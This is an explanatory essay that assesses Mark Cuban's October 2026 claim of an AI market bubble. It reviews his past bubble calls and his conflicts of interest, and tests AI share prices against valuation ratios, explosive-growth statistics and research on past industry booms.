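# Mark Cuban's claim that the AI market is in a bubble, and how to judge it

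## What Mark Cuban said in October 2026, and how it can be tested

In October 2026 Mark Cuban said on a podcast that "we're in a bubble", referring to the market around artificial intelligence (AI). Cuban is an American businessman who made his fortune in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors bid up the shares of almost any company connected to the internet. Yahoo bought his company Broadcast.com for $5.7 billion in stock in April 1999. In 2022 he co-founded Cost Plus Drugs, which aims to cut the price of medicines. Fortune (2025) described him as a longstanding judge and investor on the television programme *Shark Tank* and a part-owner of the Dallas Mavericks basketball team.

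That market is built around data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta are building them on a very large scale, using chips mainly from Nvidia and, increasingly, borrowed money. In its introduction to an episode of its podcast *The World Unpacked*, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the boom the biggest investment mania in decades. It wrote that the investors may bring about breakthroughs that create vast wealth if they are right, but could crash the US stock market and set off a recession if they are wrong.

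### The statement

Cuban was speaking on Steven Bartlett's interview podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*, in an episode released on Monday 26 October 2026. *Who Pays for the AI Bubble?* (Xaman, 2026), a newsletter essay about the episode, and *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble'* (IBTimes UK, 2026), a news report, were both published in the following days and quote the words "we're in a bubble". IBTimes UK listed his reasons for concern as speculative trading, rising corporate debt, and the risk that gains in efficiency leave some data centres underused, but this list is the outlet's paraphrase. The second half of its headline, about AI data centres that may not need "today's vast resources", is also a paraphrase, so the word "resources", which could mean chips, electricity, land or money, is a weak guide to what Cuban meant.

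*Mark Cuban Warns Hyperscaler Borrowing Could Create A "Debt Bubble"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) quotes Cuban as saying that "we literally could get into a debt bubble" in the United States and that the hyperscalers "are borrowing more than they're making". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud computing companies, here Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Cuban discussed their borrowing alongside the federal government's, and cited Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, on the government's debt. He worries that Washington and the technology companies are competing for the same lenders. Lenders can then ask for higher interest, and some other borrower, perhaps a manufacturer or a family that wants a mortgage, drops out. Economists call this crowding out. In Xaman's account, Cuban said that "something gets crowded out" but added, "I don't know which or what."

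Cuban qualified his warning in important ways. He told Bartlett, "I am the biggest proponent of AI that there is." He said that a debt bubble "could" form, and Tiarsmith, who calls this the most important word in the remark, points out that Cuban left open whether one will form at all. He also gave no date, and IBTimes UK reported that he was uncertain when the bubble might burst. A headline with "we're in a bubble" in it is accurate, but it omits these qualifications.

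### What the terms mean

A bubble is a period in which an asset's price is well above what its future earnings can justify, and buyers hold the price up because they expect to sell at a higher one. Whether a price is too high depends on future growth, which nobody can observe yet. For example, if a share will pay its owner $4 next year and the payment then grows at a steady rate forever, a standard formula values the share at $4 divided by the difference between the yearly return investors want and the growth rate. If investors want 8%, the share is worth $80 ($4 ÷ 0.05) with growth of 3% and $200 ($4 ÷ 0.02) with growth of 6%. A price of $200 would therefore be fair at 6% growth but 2.5 times the share's value at 3%.

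Someone who pays $200 because they expect 6% may simply be wrong. The market becomes a bubble when many buyers would not pay $200 for the earnings alone, but pay it because they think another buyer will soon give them $250. Testing for a bubble therefore requires examining both the earnings needed to justify the price and the behaviour of the people paying it.

The argument about debt constantly refers to capital spending and free cash flow. Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending. For the third quarter of 2026, Xaman reports that Meta had capital spending of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion, so its operations must have brought in a little under $33 billion. Meta had to cover the $2.12 billion shortfall from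 its savings or from outside investors.

A company with negative free cash flow, meaning that more cash went out than came in, can still report a healthy profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which the company uses it. Cuban's phrase "borrowing more than they're making" therefore has at least two readings. One is that new debt exceeds profits. A looser one, which is much easier to satisfy, is that spending exceeds the cash coming in and debt fills the gap.

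Borrowing makes a fall in prices more damaging and spreads the losses to more people. If a company buys $100 million of AI chips with its own money and their value drops by a quarter, the owners lose $25 million but still have $75 million of chips and no debt. If they had put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million, the same drop would leave the chips worth $5 million less than the loan. The owners would lose their whole stake, and the lender would lose $5 million if it had to seize and sell the chips. Interest also falls due every month whether or not customers turn up, so an indebted owner may have to sell when prices are already low, which pushes down the value of everyone else's chips.

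Dalio made a related point on Bartlett's podcast in the summer. He argued that enthusiasm for AI had pushed markets into bubble territory, and added that "wealth is not the same as money" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). A shareholder's wealth is the quoted share price multiplied by the number of shares they own. They have to sell shares to get money that can pay a debt, and when many shareholders need money at once, their selling drives the price down.

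### Four things "bubble" can mean

People who argue about an AI bubble often mean different things by "bubble". The word can refer to share prices, debt, physical overbuilding, or an industry built on technology that does not really work. Cuban takes a different position on each.

Cuban says flatly that share prices are in a bubble now. IBTimes UK understood him this way too, since its photo caption refers to a stock bubble. His view seems to have hardened over the autumn. In July he was still saying that this was not a traditional dot-com bubble, according to 金融界's *马克·库班警告美国数据中心或改作匹克球场* (2026), though that item, from a Chinese finance site, is machine-written and may be unreliable.

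His position on debt is a warning about what may happen, and he is not alone in it. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, with Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, starts from the premise that AI financing is now large enough to help drive yields on US government bonds towards levels last seen before the 2008 crisis. That would be the kind of crowding out Cuban has in mind. But yields also rise when the government borrows more, and Cuban also blames the deficit, so high yields alone cannot show how much of the pressure comes from data centres.

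Cuban's point about overbuilding is again a warning. In the July version, as 金融界 summarised it, he accepted that the hyperscalers are right to bet on growing use, but said that technical advances would let them serve that use with far less capacity than they are now building. The amount of computing that AI requires is the number of tasks multiplied by the computing each task takes. If use grows tenfold while the computing per task falls to a twentieth, the total halves and many buildings stand idle. If the computing per task falls only to a fifth, the total doubles. The result depends on whether use grows faster than the computing per task falls, and the two are linked because cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it. A sharp gain in efficiency would be bad for a chip maker or a landlord with loans to repay, but good for any company that buys AI services.

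Cuban does not doubt that AI is useful, but he has a low opinion of its intelligence. He told Bartlett that it uses statistics to predict the next word and has no grasp of consequences, and that he would sooner trust a guide dog to take him across a junction. Yet Xaman also describes him using it all the time. His AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, track the lawsuits and bids of competing healthcare companies and draft requests for public records of their contracts.

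Ed Zitron, a British critic of the AI industry, holds the opposite view. The Carnegie Endowment credits him as one of the first to call AI a bubble. He was Bartlett's guest two months before Cuban, and in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026) he explained why he believes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is a "con". Both men say there is an AI bubble, but evidence that AI is useful would weaken only Zitron's case.

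A technology can be valuable even if its shares are in a bubble. Cisco made the equipment that carried internet traffic, and the internet became as important as its admirers had hoped. According to Fortune (2026), Cisco was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, with a market value of $576 billion. By October 2002 its value had fallen about 90%, to around $60 billion. In April 2026 it was around $340 billion. Market value somewhat overstates what a long-term shareholder lost, because it ignores dividends and shrinks when a company buys back its own shares. Even so, people who bought Cisco shares at the peak made a terrible investment, although they were right about the internet.

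### Questions that evidence can answer

Cuban's forecast is hard to test because it has no date. If AI shares keep rising through 2027, he can reply that he never said when they would fall. A drop next month would not prove him right, since shares also fall when interest rates rise or a war breaks out. Short-term price changes are nearly useless as evidence because the trend can depend on the period chosen. Tiarsmith noted that Nvidia's shares closed on 28 October 5.89% lower than a month earlier but 15.76% higher than at the start of the year.

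What can be checked is whether the conditions Cuban describes exist now. His statement breaks down into six questions.

| Question | What would count for Cuban | What would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI share prices well above what future earnings can justify? | Prices that make sense only if profits grow faster, and for longer, than large companies have managed before | Profits that have risen about as fast as prices |
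| Are the hyperscalers borrowing more than they can comfortably repay? | Debt that grows faster than the cash from operations, year after year, and lenders who demand more interest | Debt that a company could clear with a year or two of cash if it stopped building |
| Does much of the debt sit with weaker borrowers, or outside the main companies' accounts? | Large loans that depend on a single customer, or on guarantees from a supplier such as Nvidia | Long contracts with customers who can plainly afford them |
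| Are people trading AI shares on the hope of a quick resale? | Borrowing to buy shares, and bets on daily price moves, that outgrow the market itself | Borrowing and short-term bets that merely keep pace with the market |
| Will AI companies need the data centres now under construction? | Idle chips, falling rents for computing, and efficiency that improves faster than use grows | Full data centres and steady rents, even for older chips |
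| Can revenue from AI repay the spending? | Sales too small to cover the cost of the chips before they wear out or go out of date, or sales that suppliers finance themselves | Fast-growing sales to outside customers who pay from their own budgets |

The questions about prices and trading together decide whether "we're in a bubble" is true in the strict sense, because the definition requires both an unjustified price and buyers who count on resale. Revenue and the need for data centres affect the answer about prices, since they determine future earnings. The two questions about debt concern how far the damage would spread. Cuban could be right about share prices and wrong about debt, in which case a crash would fall mostly on shareholders, many of whom would still have large gains from earlier years. Or share prices could prove reasonable for the strongest companies, while smaller ones that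 borrowed heavily to build for them fail.

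## Cuban's earlier statements about bubbles, and how they turned out

Cuban's remark drew attention partly because of his history. Xaman wrote that when Cuban calls a bubble "he isn't guessing", since he has sold into one before. This reasoning relies on one famous success. A fairer way to judge an investor's claim is to list their earlier ones, including the forgotten ones, compare each with what followed, and ask what the investor stood to gain. Cuban has given interviews for decades, so any list will miss some remarks, and his views on other markets, such as cryptocurrency, would need a separate list.

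### The sale of Broadcast.com

In the mid-1990s Cuban and his partner Todd Wagner founded AudioNet to broadcast sports over the internet. They later added video and renamed it Broadcast.com. Wagner recalled telling Yahoo and AOL that they could buy the company or "play catch-up" (Daniel, 2024, *Billionaire Mark Cuban says ‘we’re not in a tech bubble’*). Yahoo bought the company with its own shares, so the sale alone would not have protected Cuban from the dot-com crash. His fortune survived because he also hedged those shares, according to Axios' *Mark Cuban*.

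This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. A founder with nearly all his wealth in one company has good reason to sell it, and to insure any shares he gets in return, even if he has no idea where the market is going. Cuban also did not sell at the very top, as Xaman says he did. Cisco's stock, for example, kept rising until March 2000, eleven months after the April 1999 sale.

Luck also produces many well-timed sales. Suppose one founder in ten is good at timing, and these skilled founders sell in the last year of a boom 60% of the time. Suppose the others do so 20% of the time, which is what chance would give in a five-year boom. Out of 1,000 founders, 60 of the 100 skilled ones and 180 of the 900 others would sell in that last year, so only a quarter of the well-timed sellers (60 of 240) would be skilled. These numbers are invented, but most well-timed sellers will be unskilled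 whenever skill is rare and lucky timing is common.

Cuban's defenders can also point to his sale of MicroSolutions, his first company. Daniel notes that Cuban sold it to CompuServe for $6 million in 1990, just before a price war brought computer prices down. In the invented example, a second well-timed sale would raise the share of gifted sellers from a quarter to a half. But selling a business before its industry turns shows that the owner knows the industry, which is different from knowing when a whole stock market is too high.

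*Mark Cuban Does the Bubble Beat* (2015), a commentary from the Washington economics think tank CEPR, compared Cuban to a lottery winner, who does not become an expert on probability by winning. The comparison is a little unfair because Cuban, unlike a lottery player, had relevant information. He could check Yahoo's offer against his own company's accounts, though he had no such information about the rest of the market.

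### The 2015 warning about start-ups

In March 2015, Cuban argued in *Why This Tech Bubble is Worse Than the Tech Bubble of 2000*, a post on his personal blog, Blog Maverick, that private investors had created a bubble in apps and small technology companies. Many of these investors were "angels", individuals who fund young companies with their own money, and he put their number in the United States at 225,000. Others were investing as little as $5,000 through equity crowdfunding, in which members of the public buy small stakes in private companies.

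His argument was about liquidity, or how easily an owner can sell. In 2000, shareholders in a hopeless internet company could at least sell their shares on the stock exchange, even if at a loss. An angel investor with a stake in a private app company had nowhere to sell it. Cuban blamed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, for making it too hard for small companies to go public. He was certain that most angels and crowdfunders were already "under water", meaning their stakes were worth less than the investors had paid.

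Replies came within days. Primack (2015), in *Mark Cuban is wrong about today’s tech ‘bubble’*, pointed out that nearly all angels were accredited investors, which in practice meant millionaires or people earning at least $200,000 a year. The rules that would open crowdfunding to everyone else were not yet final and would probably cap each person's investment. In 2000, by contrast, anyone could put their life savings into dot-com shares. Primack asked how losing all of a $5,000 investment in a start-up could be worse than losing $75,000 of $100,000 in listed shares. He conceded that technology valuations might prove even more inflated than in 2000.

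CEPR also disagreed about valuations. It calculated that American corporate stock was worth more than 30 times trend earnings (profits with the business cycle smoothed out) at the peak in 2000, compared with about 20 times in 2015. The earlier bubble had also driven investment and consumer spending across the economy. CEPR wrote that if the overvalued technology companies of 2015 lost 95% of their value overnight, few people outside Silicon Valley would notice.

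No crash on the scale of 2000 followed, and the private boom went on for another six years. Daniel reports that nearly 600 private companies reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2021 alone, and that a record 397 companies went public that year, so some investors could cash out even though Cuban had said they couldn't. By 2023, the numbers had fallen sharply, to 71 companies reaching $1 billion and 153 going public. Trace Cohen, a reader commenting on Cuban's post, said angel investments usually take five to eight years to produce a return. For money invested in 2015, that means 2020 to 2023, which includes both the boom and the slump.

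Cuban's claim that most angel investors were under water is harder to judge, because angels do not have to publish their returns. He may have been right about the typical angel, since a few large successes can produce high total returns even when most investors lose money. But he inferred the losses from the lack of buyers, and a stake that nobody can sell this year may still be worth a great deal later. His comparison with 2000 looks wrong about both the size of the bubble and the harm it did.

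### From "not in a tech bubble" to OpenAI's spending

By February 2024 the excitement over ChatGPT had lifted the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, above 5,000 for the first time. Cuban told Daniel, "We are not in a tech bubble", and saw no similarities to the dot-com era. His reason, which others could check, was that "ridiculous companies" were not going public or raising money, and the low counts for 2023 supported him. The one risk he acknowledged was that so much of the market's wealth was in seven companies that compete with one another.

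That call has held up so far. In the autumn of 2026, a price ticker above Tiarsmith's article showed the index at 7,738, about 50% higher than in February 2024. But rising prices alone cannot prove that there was no bubble.

In July 2025 he was more worried about the traders. He wrote to Axios that individual traders could now "move stocks more than analysts can", and that young people who had grown up with meme coins treated shares the same way. A meme coin is a cryptocurrency with no business behind it, bought because it is popular or funny. "Everything is a meme to individual traders these days," he wrote, and he included Nvidia and the other giant technology companies. He was describing behaviour, based on the "kids" he talked to, and made no forecast. If his description is accurate, it meets half of the definition of a bubble, since people who trade Nvidia like a meme coin are not buying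 it for its future earnings.

A few months later he seemed to have different people in mind. In a late 2025 interview, Masters of Scale's *Mark Cuban’s investment strategy in the world of AI*, the AI investor Rana el Kaliouby asked him whether AI was in a bubble, and he said "No". He recalled that in 1999 people in taxis talked only about stocks, and television was full of advertisements for share trading. "You don't really see that now," he said, except from friends bragging about the Nvidia shares they had bought long ago. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Axios. Taxi conversations may also be a poor gauge of a market in which people trade and swap tips on their phones.

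He did see one bubble, in the contest between the companies that build the leading AI models. Each was spending everything it could in case the market ended up with a single winner, as internet search had with Google. He expected that they would eventually be unable to "just borrow money", because lenders and investors would start to look at the business itself. He had therefore raised the concern about borrowing a year before it made headlines in October 2026.

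News Controller's *The AI bubble debate* (2025), a repost of a November 2025 Business Insider round-up, quotes Cuban doubting the dot-com comparison, but the quotations come from a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Counting them as his opinion in November 2025 would make him look more consistent than he was.

Cuban criticised AI spending most harshly in a live interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in the spring of 2026, transcribed in StationLM's *Mark Cuban* (2026). Kantrowitz said that OpenAI had raised $110 billion and planned to spend more than $1 trillion on infrastructure, and asked about the return it would need. "They'll never get it," Cuban said. He expected computing to become cheaper faster than the company assumed, and thought the market might support three or four winners at most. Anyone else, he said, would have "just spent a trillion dollars to be an app".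 Kantrowitz objected that the companies were starting to specialise, which could leave room for several of them. Cuban accepted this for Anthropic, whose focus on programming he admired, but could not name a comparable niche for OpenAI.

This is a real forecast that has not yet proved right or wrong. It has no deadline, and it concerns a private company, so listed share prices cannot show whether it was right.

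### July and October 2026 compared

On 20 July 2026 Cuban appeared on *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors. He accepted that there was a kind of AI bubble, but said it was not a traditional dot-com bubble because ordinary people were not caught up in it. According to the episode summary in All-In's *Mark Cuban on the AI Bubble* (2026), he argued that it would mainly wipe out venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, and other private funds. He compared the bubble with the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s and left unused.

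His October warning sounds much broader, since it covered the whole country's debt and, according to IBTimes UK, speculative trading.

Cuban's July and October comments on debt mostly address different questions. In July the question was who would lose their investment if AI companies failed. That could be venture capitalists even if heavy borrowing also raises interest rates for everyone. In October he was adding the hyperscalers' borrowing to the government's. According to Tiarsmith, he said the 10-year rate, which Washington pays to borrow for ten years, was "like 5.2%", that the government's interest bill was already $1 trillion a year, and that something would have to give if rates went to 6%, 8% or 10%.

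Cuban does seem to have changed his mind about trading. If ordinary people were not caught up in the market in July, speculation by the public should not have been a reason for alarm three months later. He may have returned to the view he gave Axios in 2025, or he may have meant professional traders. The press reports only paraphrase his October view of trading, so this comparison is less certain than the one about debt.

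Events may also have changed his opinion. AI shares fell sharply a week after the *All-In* episode, on reports that Nvidia planned to finance a $250 billion build-out for OpenAI, and in October he said that Nvidia was in effect "subsidizing half the industry". Revising an opinion when the facts change is sensible, but quoting only the October interview leaves out that Cuban had recently expected most of the damage to stay among professional investors.

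That July view was probably too reassuring in any case. Pension funds and university endowments invest in venture capital and private funds, so some of those losses would reach people who have never heard of the start-ups. Millions more people own shares in Nvidia and the hyperscalers through retirement accounts that track the stock market.

### The tests he has used

Over the years, Cuban has named several signs of a bubble, but he has not applied the same ones each time.

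| Sign of a bubble | When he used it | In the reported remarks of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless companies go public | 2024, to argue that there was no bubble | Absent |
| Everyone talks about shares, even in taxis | Late 2025, to argue that there was no bubble | Perhaps present, as "speculative trading" in a paraphrase |
| Owners have nowhere to sell | 2015, to argue that there was a bubble | Absent |
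| A few companies hold much of the market's wealth | February 2024, as the one risk he saw | Absent as such, though the hyperscalers are among those companies |
| Companies spend more than they bring in | Late 2025 and April 2026, about AI model makers | Present, in his own words, and now about the hyperscalers |

Cuban still uses his test about spending and debt, but the test he described most precisely was about worthless companies. In the 2024 interview with Fridman, he said that a rush of "skins on other people's models" onto the stock market would probably be the start of a bubble. By skins he meant companies that add little more than a new interface to AI that someone else built. If he now believes there is a bubble without such a rush, he has changed his standard, and the reports of the October interview do not explain why.

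Cuban's claim is some evidence of a bubble because he does not call one every year. He said there wasn't one in February 2024 and again in late 2025. Listeners learn almost nothing from another warning by a commentator who always predicts a crash, even though that commentator will eventually be right.

### His own AI investments

Cuban has invested in the industry he is judging. He has mentioned stakes in Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from plain-language descriptions; Synthesia, a British company that makes lifelike video avatars; and AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. He told el Kaliouby that he had become Synthesia's first investor seven or eight years earlier, and she said the company was reportedly worth $4 billion.

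An investor who hopes to sell such stakes wants buyers to stay enthusiastic, which gives Cuban a reason to deny that there is a bubble. His claim that there is one goes against his interest, so it deserves a little more trust.

Cuban's companies, however, could gain if the data centre builders he criticises overspend. Lovable and Synthesia need computing power and would benefit if a glut made it cheap. AMI is betting on a different kind of AI from the language models behind ChatGPT. In the April interview, Cuban predicted that models with an understanding of the physical world would overtake today's leaders. He may sincerely believe this and have invested for that reason, but when he says OpenAI will never earn back its spending, he is also criticising a competitor of a company he part-owns.

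His July advice is more awkward, given his view that month that ordinary investors were not caught up in the bubble. According to the *All-In* summary, he urged start-ups in investors' portfolios to go public now, so they could use their shares to buy other companies. This is sound advice for owners who think share prices are high, and Yahoo paid for Broadcast.com this way. But it would also bring more young AI companies to the stock market, possibly including some that run on other people's models, as Lovable does. Ordinary investors would be among those buying the new shares.

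## Whether AI share prices pass the tests for a bubble

Between 2015 and 2026 Cuban used at least five different signs of a bubble. Someone who picks a sign after seeing the figures can reach almost any verdict. If five unrelated tests each give a false alarm 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one will give a false alarm in a sound market. People who deny a bubble can likewise quote whichever measure looks normal. In November 2026 one common measure put American shares slightly below their ten-year average valuation, while another put them close to the dot-com peak.

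The remedy is to choose the test, and the result that would count as a bubble, before reading the data. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, did this in late 2025. He wrote in *Bubble Watch, Part 4* that there was no bubble yet, and that a huge wave of companies going public in 2026 would be a sign of one. The threshold should also come from earlier booms, including those that did not end in a crash, so that the test does not treat every boom like the dot-com years.

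### Price against earnings

The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. A $50 share in a company that earns $2 a share has a ratio of 25. The trailing ratio uses the past year's profit, and the forward ratio uses analysts' forecasts for the next twelve months. The economist Robert Shiller devised the cyclically adjusted ratio, which divides the price by the average inflation-adjusted profit per share of the past ten years, so that one unusually good or bad year has little effect.

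The forward price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 was 23.1 in late October 2025, according to Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, and 22.2 in mid-January, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) reported that by 5 November 2026 the ratio had fallen to 17.7, below its ten-year average of 19.1. Prices had risen 7% since the start of the year, but analysts had raised their profit forecasts by 34%.

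That reading came on the day of a sharp sell-off. A week later the index closed at 7,592, 2.9% below its October record, according to Morningstar's *S&P 500 Falls 0.35% to 7592.40* (2026). At that price, the ratio based on the same forecasts is a little above 18, which is still ordinary.

The cyclically adjusted ratio looks far worse. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Lamont put it at 40 in February, compared with 45 at the dot-com peak and more than 90 in Japan in the late 1980s. The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026) gave a figure near 39 for early November. The site uses AI to help write its articles, so its figure is best treated as approximate, but it is close to Lamont's.

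Both ratios use the same share prices, so the difference lies in the profits. Analysts expect the next year's profits to be about 2.2 times the average of the past ten years (39 divided by 17.7). If profits have risen permanently, the ten-year average is out of date and the cyclically adjusted ratio exaggerates how expensive shares are. But if profits are at a temporary peak, the forward ratio makes shares look cheap when they are riskiest.

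Analysts' profit forecasts have been too high on average, which is a reason for caution. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* that, by Lamont's calculation, analysts since 1985 have predicted average profit growth of 13% a year for the S&P 500, while companies delivered about 7%. By June 2026 their long-term forecast had reached 20.2% a year, higher than the 18.6% they forecast in 2000. If next year's profits fall 20% short of the forecast, a forward price-to-earnings ratio of 17.7 becomes 22.1.

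Some strategists therefore argue that the bubble may be in profits. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs said in August that there did not appear to be a valuation bubble in technology but "there may be an earnings bubble". Lichtenberg reported that Peter Berezin of BCA Research had been making a similar argument for months. Berezin compared the AI trade with boom-and-bust industries such as banking before 2008.

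Accounting rules allow AI companies' combined profits to rise before any customer has paid for AI, without any fraud. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that cost the chip maker $40 billion to produce, and spreads the expense over five years. In the first year, the chip maker reports a $60 billion profit and the buyer reports a $20 billion expense, so their combined profit rises by $40 billion. If the buyer then stops ordering, the chip maker immediately stops earning that $60 billion, but the buyer still reports a $20 billion expense in each of the next four years.

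#### What a ratio implies about growth

Nvidia and Cisco show how much the AI and dot-com booms differ. Cisco was worth $576 billion in March 2000, about 216 times the profit of about $2.7 billion in its annual accounts for the year to July 2000. Nvidia was worth $4.49 trillion in March 2026 (Sarkar and Wells, *Is There an AI Bubble?*, 2026), about 37 times its profit of about $120 billion for the year to January.

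Suppose an investor buys shares at 37 times annual profit and wants a return of 8% a year for ten years. If the company pays no dividends, its share price has to multiply by 2.16 (1.08 to the tenth power). If the ratio also falls to an ordinary 18 by then, profit has to multiply by 2.16 × 37 ÷ 18, or about 4.4. That is growth of 16% a year, which would take Nvidia's annual profit above $500 billion.

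By the same calculation, Cisco's profit had to grow 26-fold in a decade, or 38% a year, to justify its share price in 2000. That was close to impossible, and profit roughly tripled instead. The 16% a year that Nvidia needs is much lower, though still high for such a large company. Whether AI can generate the revenue is a separate question.

Valuation ratios are also a poor guide to when prices will fall. Lamont published research in 1996 arguing that the American market was overvalued. Over the next few years the S&P 500 doubled and the Nasdaq tripled.

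### Testing for explosive growth

Other tests use only the path of prices. The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the best known of these in 2015. In an ordinary market, the price moves roughly as a random walk, so its current level does not help predict the next change. In a bubble, each rise draws in more buyers, so the price climbs faster the higher it gets, which statisticians call explosive growth.

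The test estimates an equation, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives in a simple form:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here yₜ is usually the logarithm of the price in month t, and Δyₜ is its change since the month before. The constant α captures steady growth, the ψ terms allow for momentum from recent months, and εₜ is random noise. The test starts from the null hypothesis that β is zero and the price is a random walk. It rejects that hypothesis if β is clearly above zero, which means explosive growth. If β is 0.05, for instance, every 10% rise in the price adds about half a percentage point to the rise expected in the following month.

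Fitting the equation once to several decades of data would mix booms with crashes and could miss both. For each month, Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore fit it to every stretch of data that ends in that month and exceeds a minimum length, and keep the largest result. They then compare that result with those from simulated random walks, and count the month as explosive if the real result exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones. This lets an economist date an episode while it is happening.

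Two of the inventors have applied the test to AI shares. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq market and in six of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, but not Apple). But the estimates put all the shares close to the boundary between a random walk and explosive growth, and only Nvidia and Tesla, in 2017–2021, were mildly beyond it. A follow-up by the same researchers, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), reported "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of the seven, concentrated in a few names such as Nvidia.

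The obvious weakness is that a price can grow explosively because the business does. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a technology that raises dividend growth for some years and then fades, in a market where everyone pays the right price. Early on, most of the extra growth is still to come. As it gets closer, the part of the price that reflects it grows at almost the same rate as a bubble would in the same model, about 3% a year. In simulations of such markets, the standard test wrongly found a bubble 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the price measure, although its false-positive rate should have been 5%.

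As an adjustment, they measured how the Nasdaq had moved with patents, productivity and investment in information technology between 2006 and 2019, used that relationship to predict a justified price for 2020–2025, and tested only the gap between the actual and predicted prices. The gap showed no explosive growth, and the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below its predicted level. Nvidia had the strongest signal of explosive growth before the adjustment and none after it, while Tesla still had one. For the dot-com years, the same method still found explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000, but not with some alternative choices of data.

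This is useful evidence against a bubble, but the correction may remove too much. If overexcited investors pay for unnecessary data centres, the spending counts as investment in technology and raises the justified price. Chen and colleagues recognise this and say that finding no sign of a bubble in the gap does not prove there was no speculation.

Their own estimates suggest the problem is serious. In the relationship fitted to 2006–2019, a 10% rise in technology investment raises the justified price by about 23%, if patents and productivity stay the same. In the relationship fitted to 1975–1990, which they used for the dot-com boom, the same rise increases the justified price by only about 4%. The correction therefore allows a spending boom to justify a much larger price increase today than it did in the 1990s.

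Chen and colleagues also disagree with Basele and colleagues about the uncorrected test. In monthly Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2025, Chen's team found explosive behavior only at the dot-com peak, and none in the AI years. The results may differ partly because Basele and colleagues began their sample in 2017. If so, the test's result depends on the start date, which makes it less reliable.

Sarkar and Wells, two statisticians at Cornell University, tested twelve technology and chip companies in 2022–2026, allowing for changes over time in how widely share prices swing. An older version of the test, which can mistake a burst of large swings for explosive growth, found bubbles in eleven of the companies. Sarkar and Wells found them in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. They accepted a false-alarm rate of about 10%, so roughly one of the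 twelve companies might be flagged by chance. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole.

Three of the episodes, in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, began in September or October 2025 and were still going when the data ended in 2026. Nvidia's ran from November 2023 to September 2024. An episode ends when the price stops accelerating, which can happen without buyers losing money. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the collapse indicated by the test.

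These studies give little evidence that the whole American market was in an explosive bubble, and somewhat more that some chip makers were. Their data don't cover the autumn of 2026, or even May 2026, the most extreme month for chip shares, when Micron rose 87.8% and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix rose 78.6%.

### Fama's objection, and what happened after 40 booms

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, doubts that such tests can work. He is the leading advocate of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. He argues that people are confident something was a bubble only after it has burst, and that the word means little unless someone can identify a bubble beforehand. Advisor Perspectives (2017) places his objection within the weak form of the hypothesis, which holds that past prices do not help predict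 future prices.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) took up the challenge in *Bubbles for Fama*, using the returns of American industries from 1926 to 2014 and international data from 1985. They included every industry that had boomed, whether or not it later crashed, because choosing only famous crashes would have guaranteed the answer. According to LeCompte's summary in *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns*, an industry had boomed if its shares rose by more than 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and by at least 50% over five years. They counted a fall of 40% or more within the following two years as a crash.

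They found 40 such booms in the United States, of which 21 crashed within two years. The chance of a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period was only 14%, so a crash was nearly four times as likely after a boom. Some investors who stayed in the other 19 did very well. The Irrelevant Investor, a finance blog, gives the example of health care shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year on average for another three years.

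Fama was right about average returns. Greenwood and colleagues found that industries did not, on average, do unusually badly after a boom. Crashes could still be common. If half of all booms were followed by a 40% loss and half by a 70% gain, the average return would be 15%, and an investor who sold every time an industry boomed would miss that gain.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether identifying a bubble means knowing that selling today will be profitable, or only that a crash is much more likely than usual. Past prices help in judging the risk of a crash, but the size of a boom is not enough to show that selling today will be profitable. Greenwood and colleagues also improved their forecasts by using other features of a boom, such as volatility, trading volume, new share issues and how the price had risen. Fama can reply that they chose these features with knowledge of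 the past, and that the forecasts still need to be tested on the next boom.

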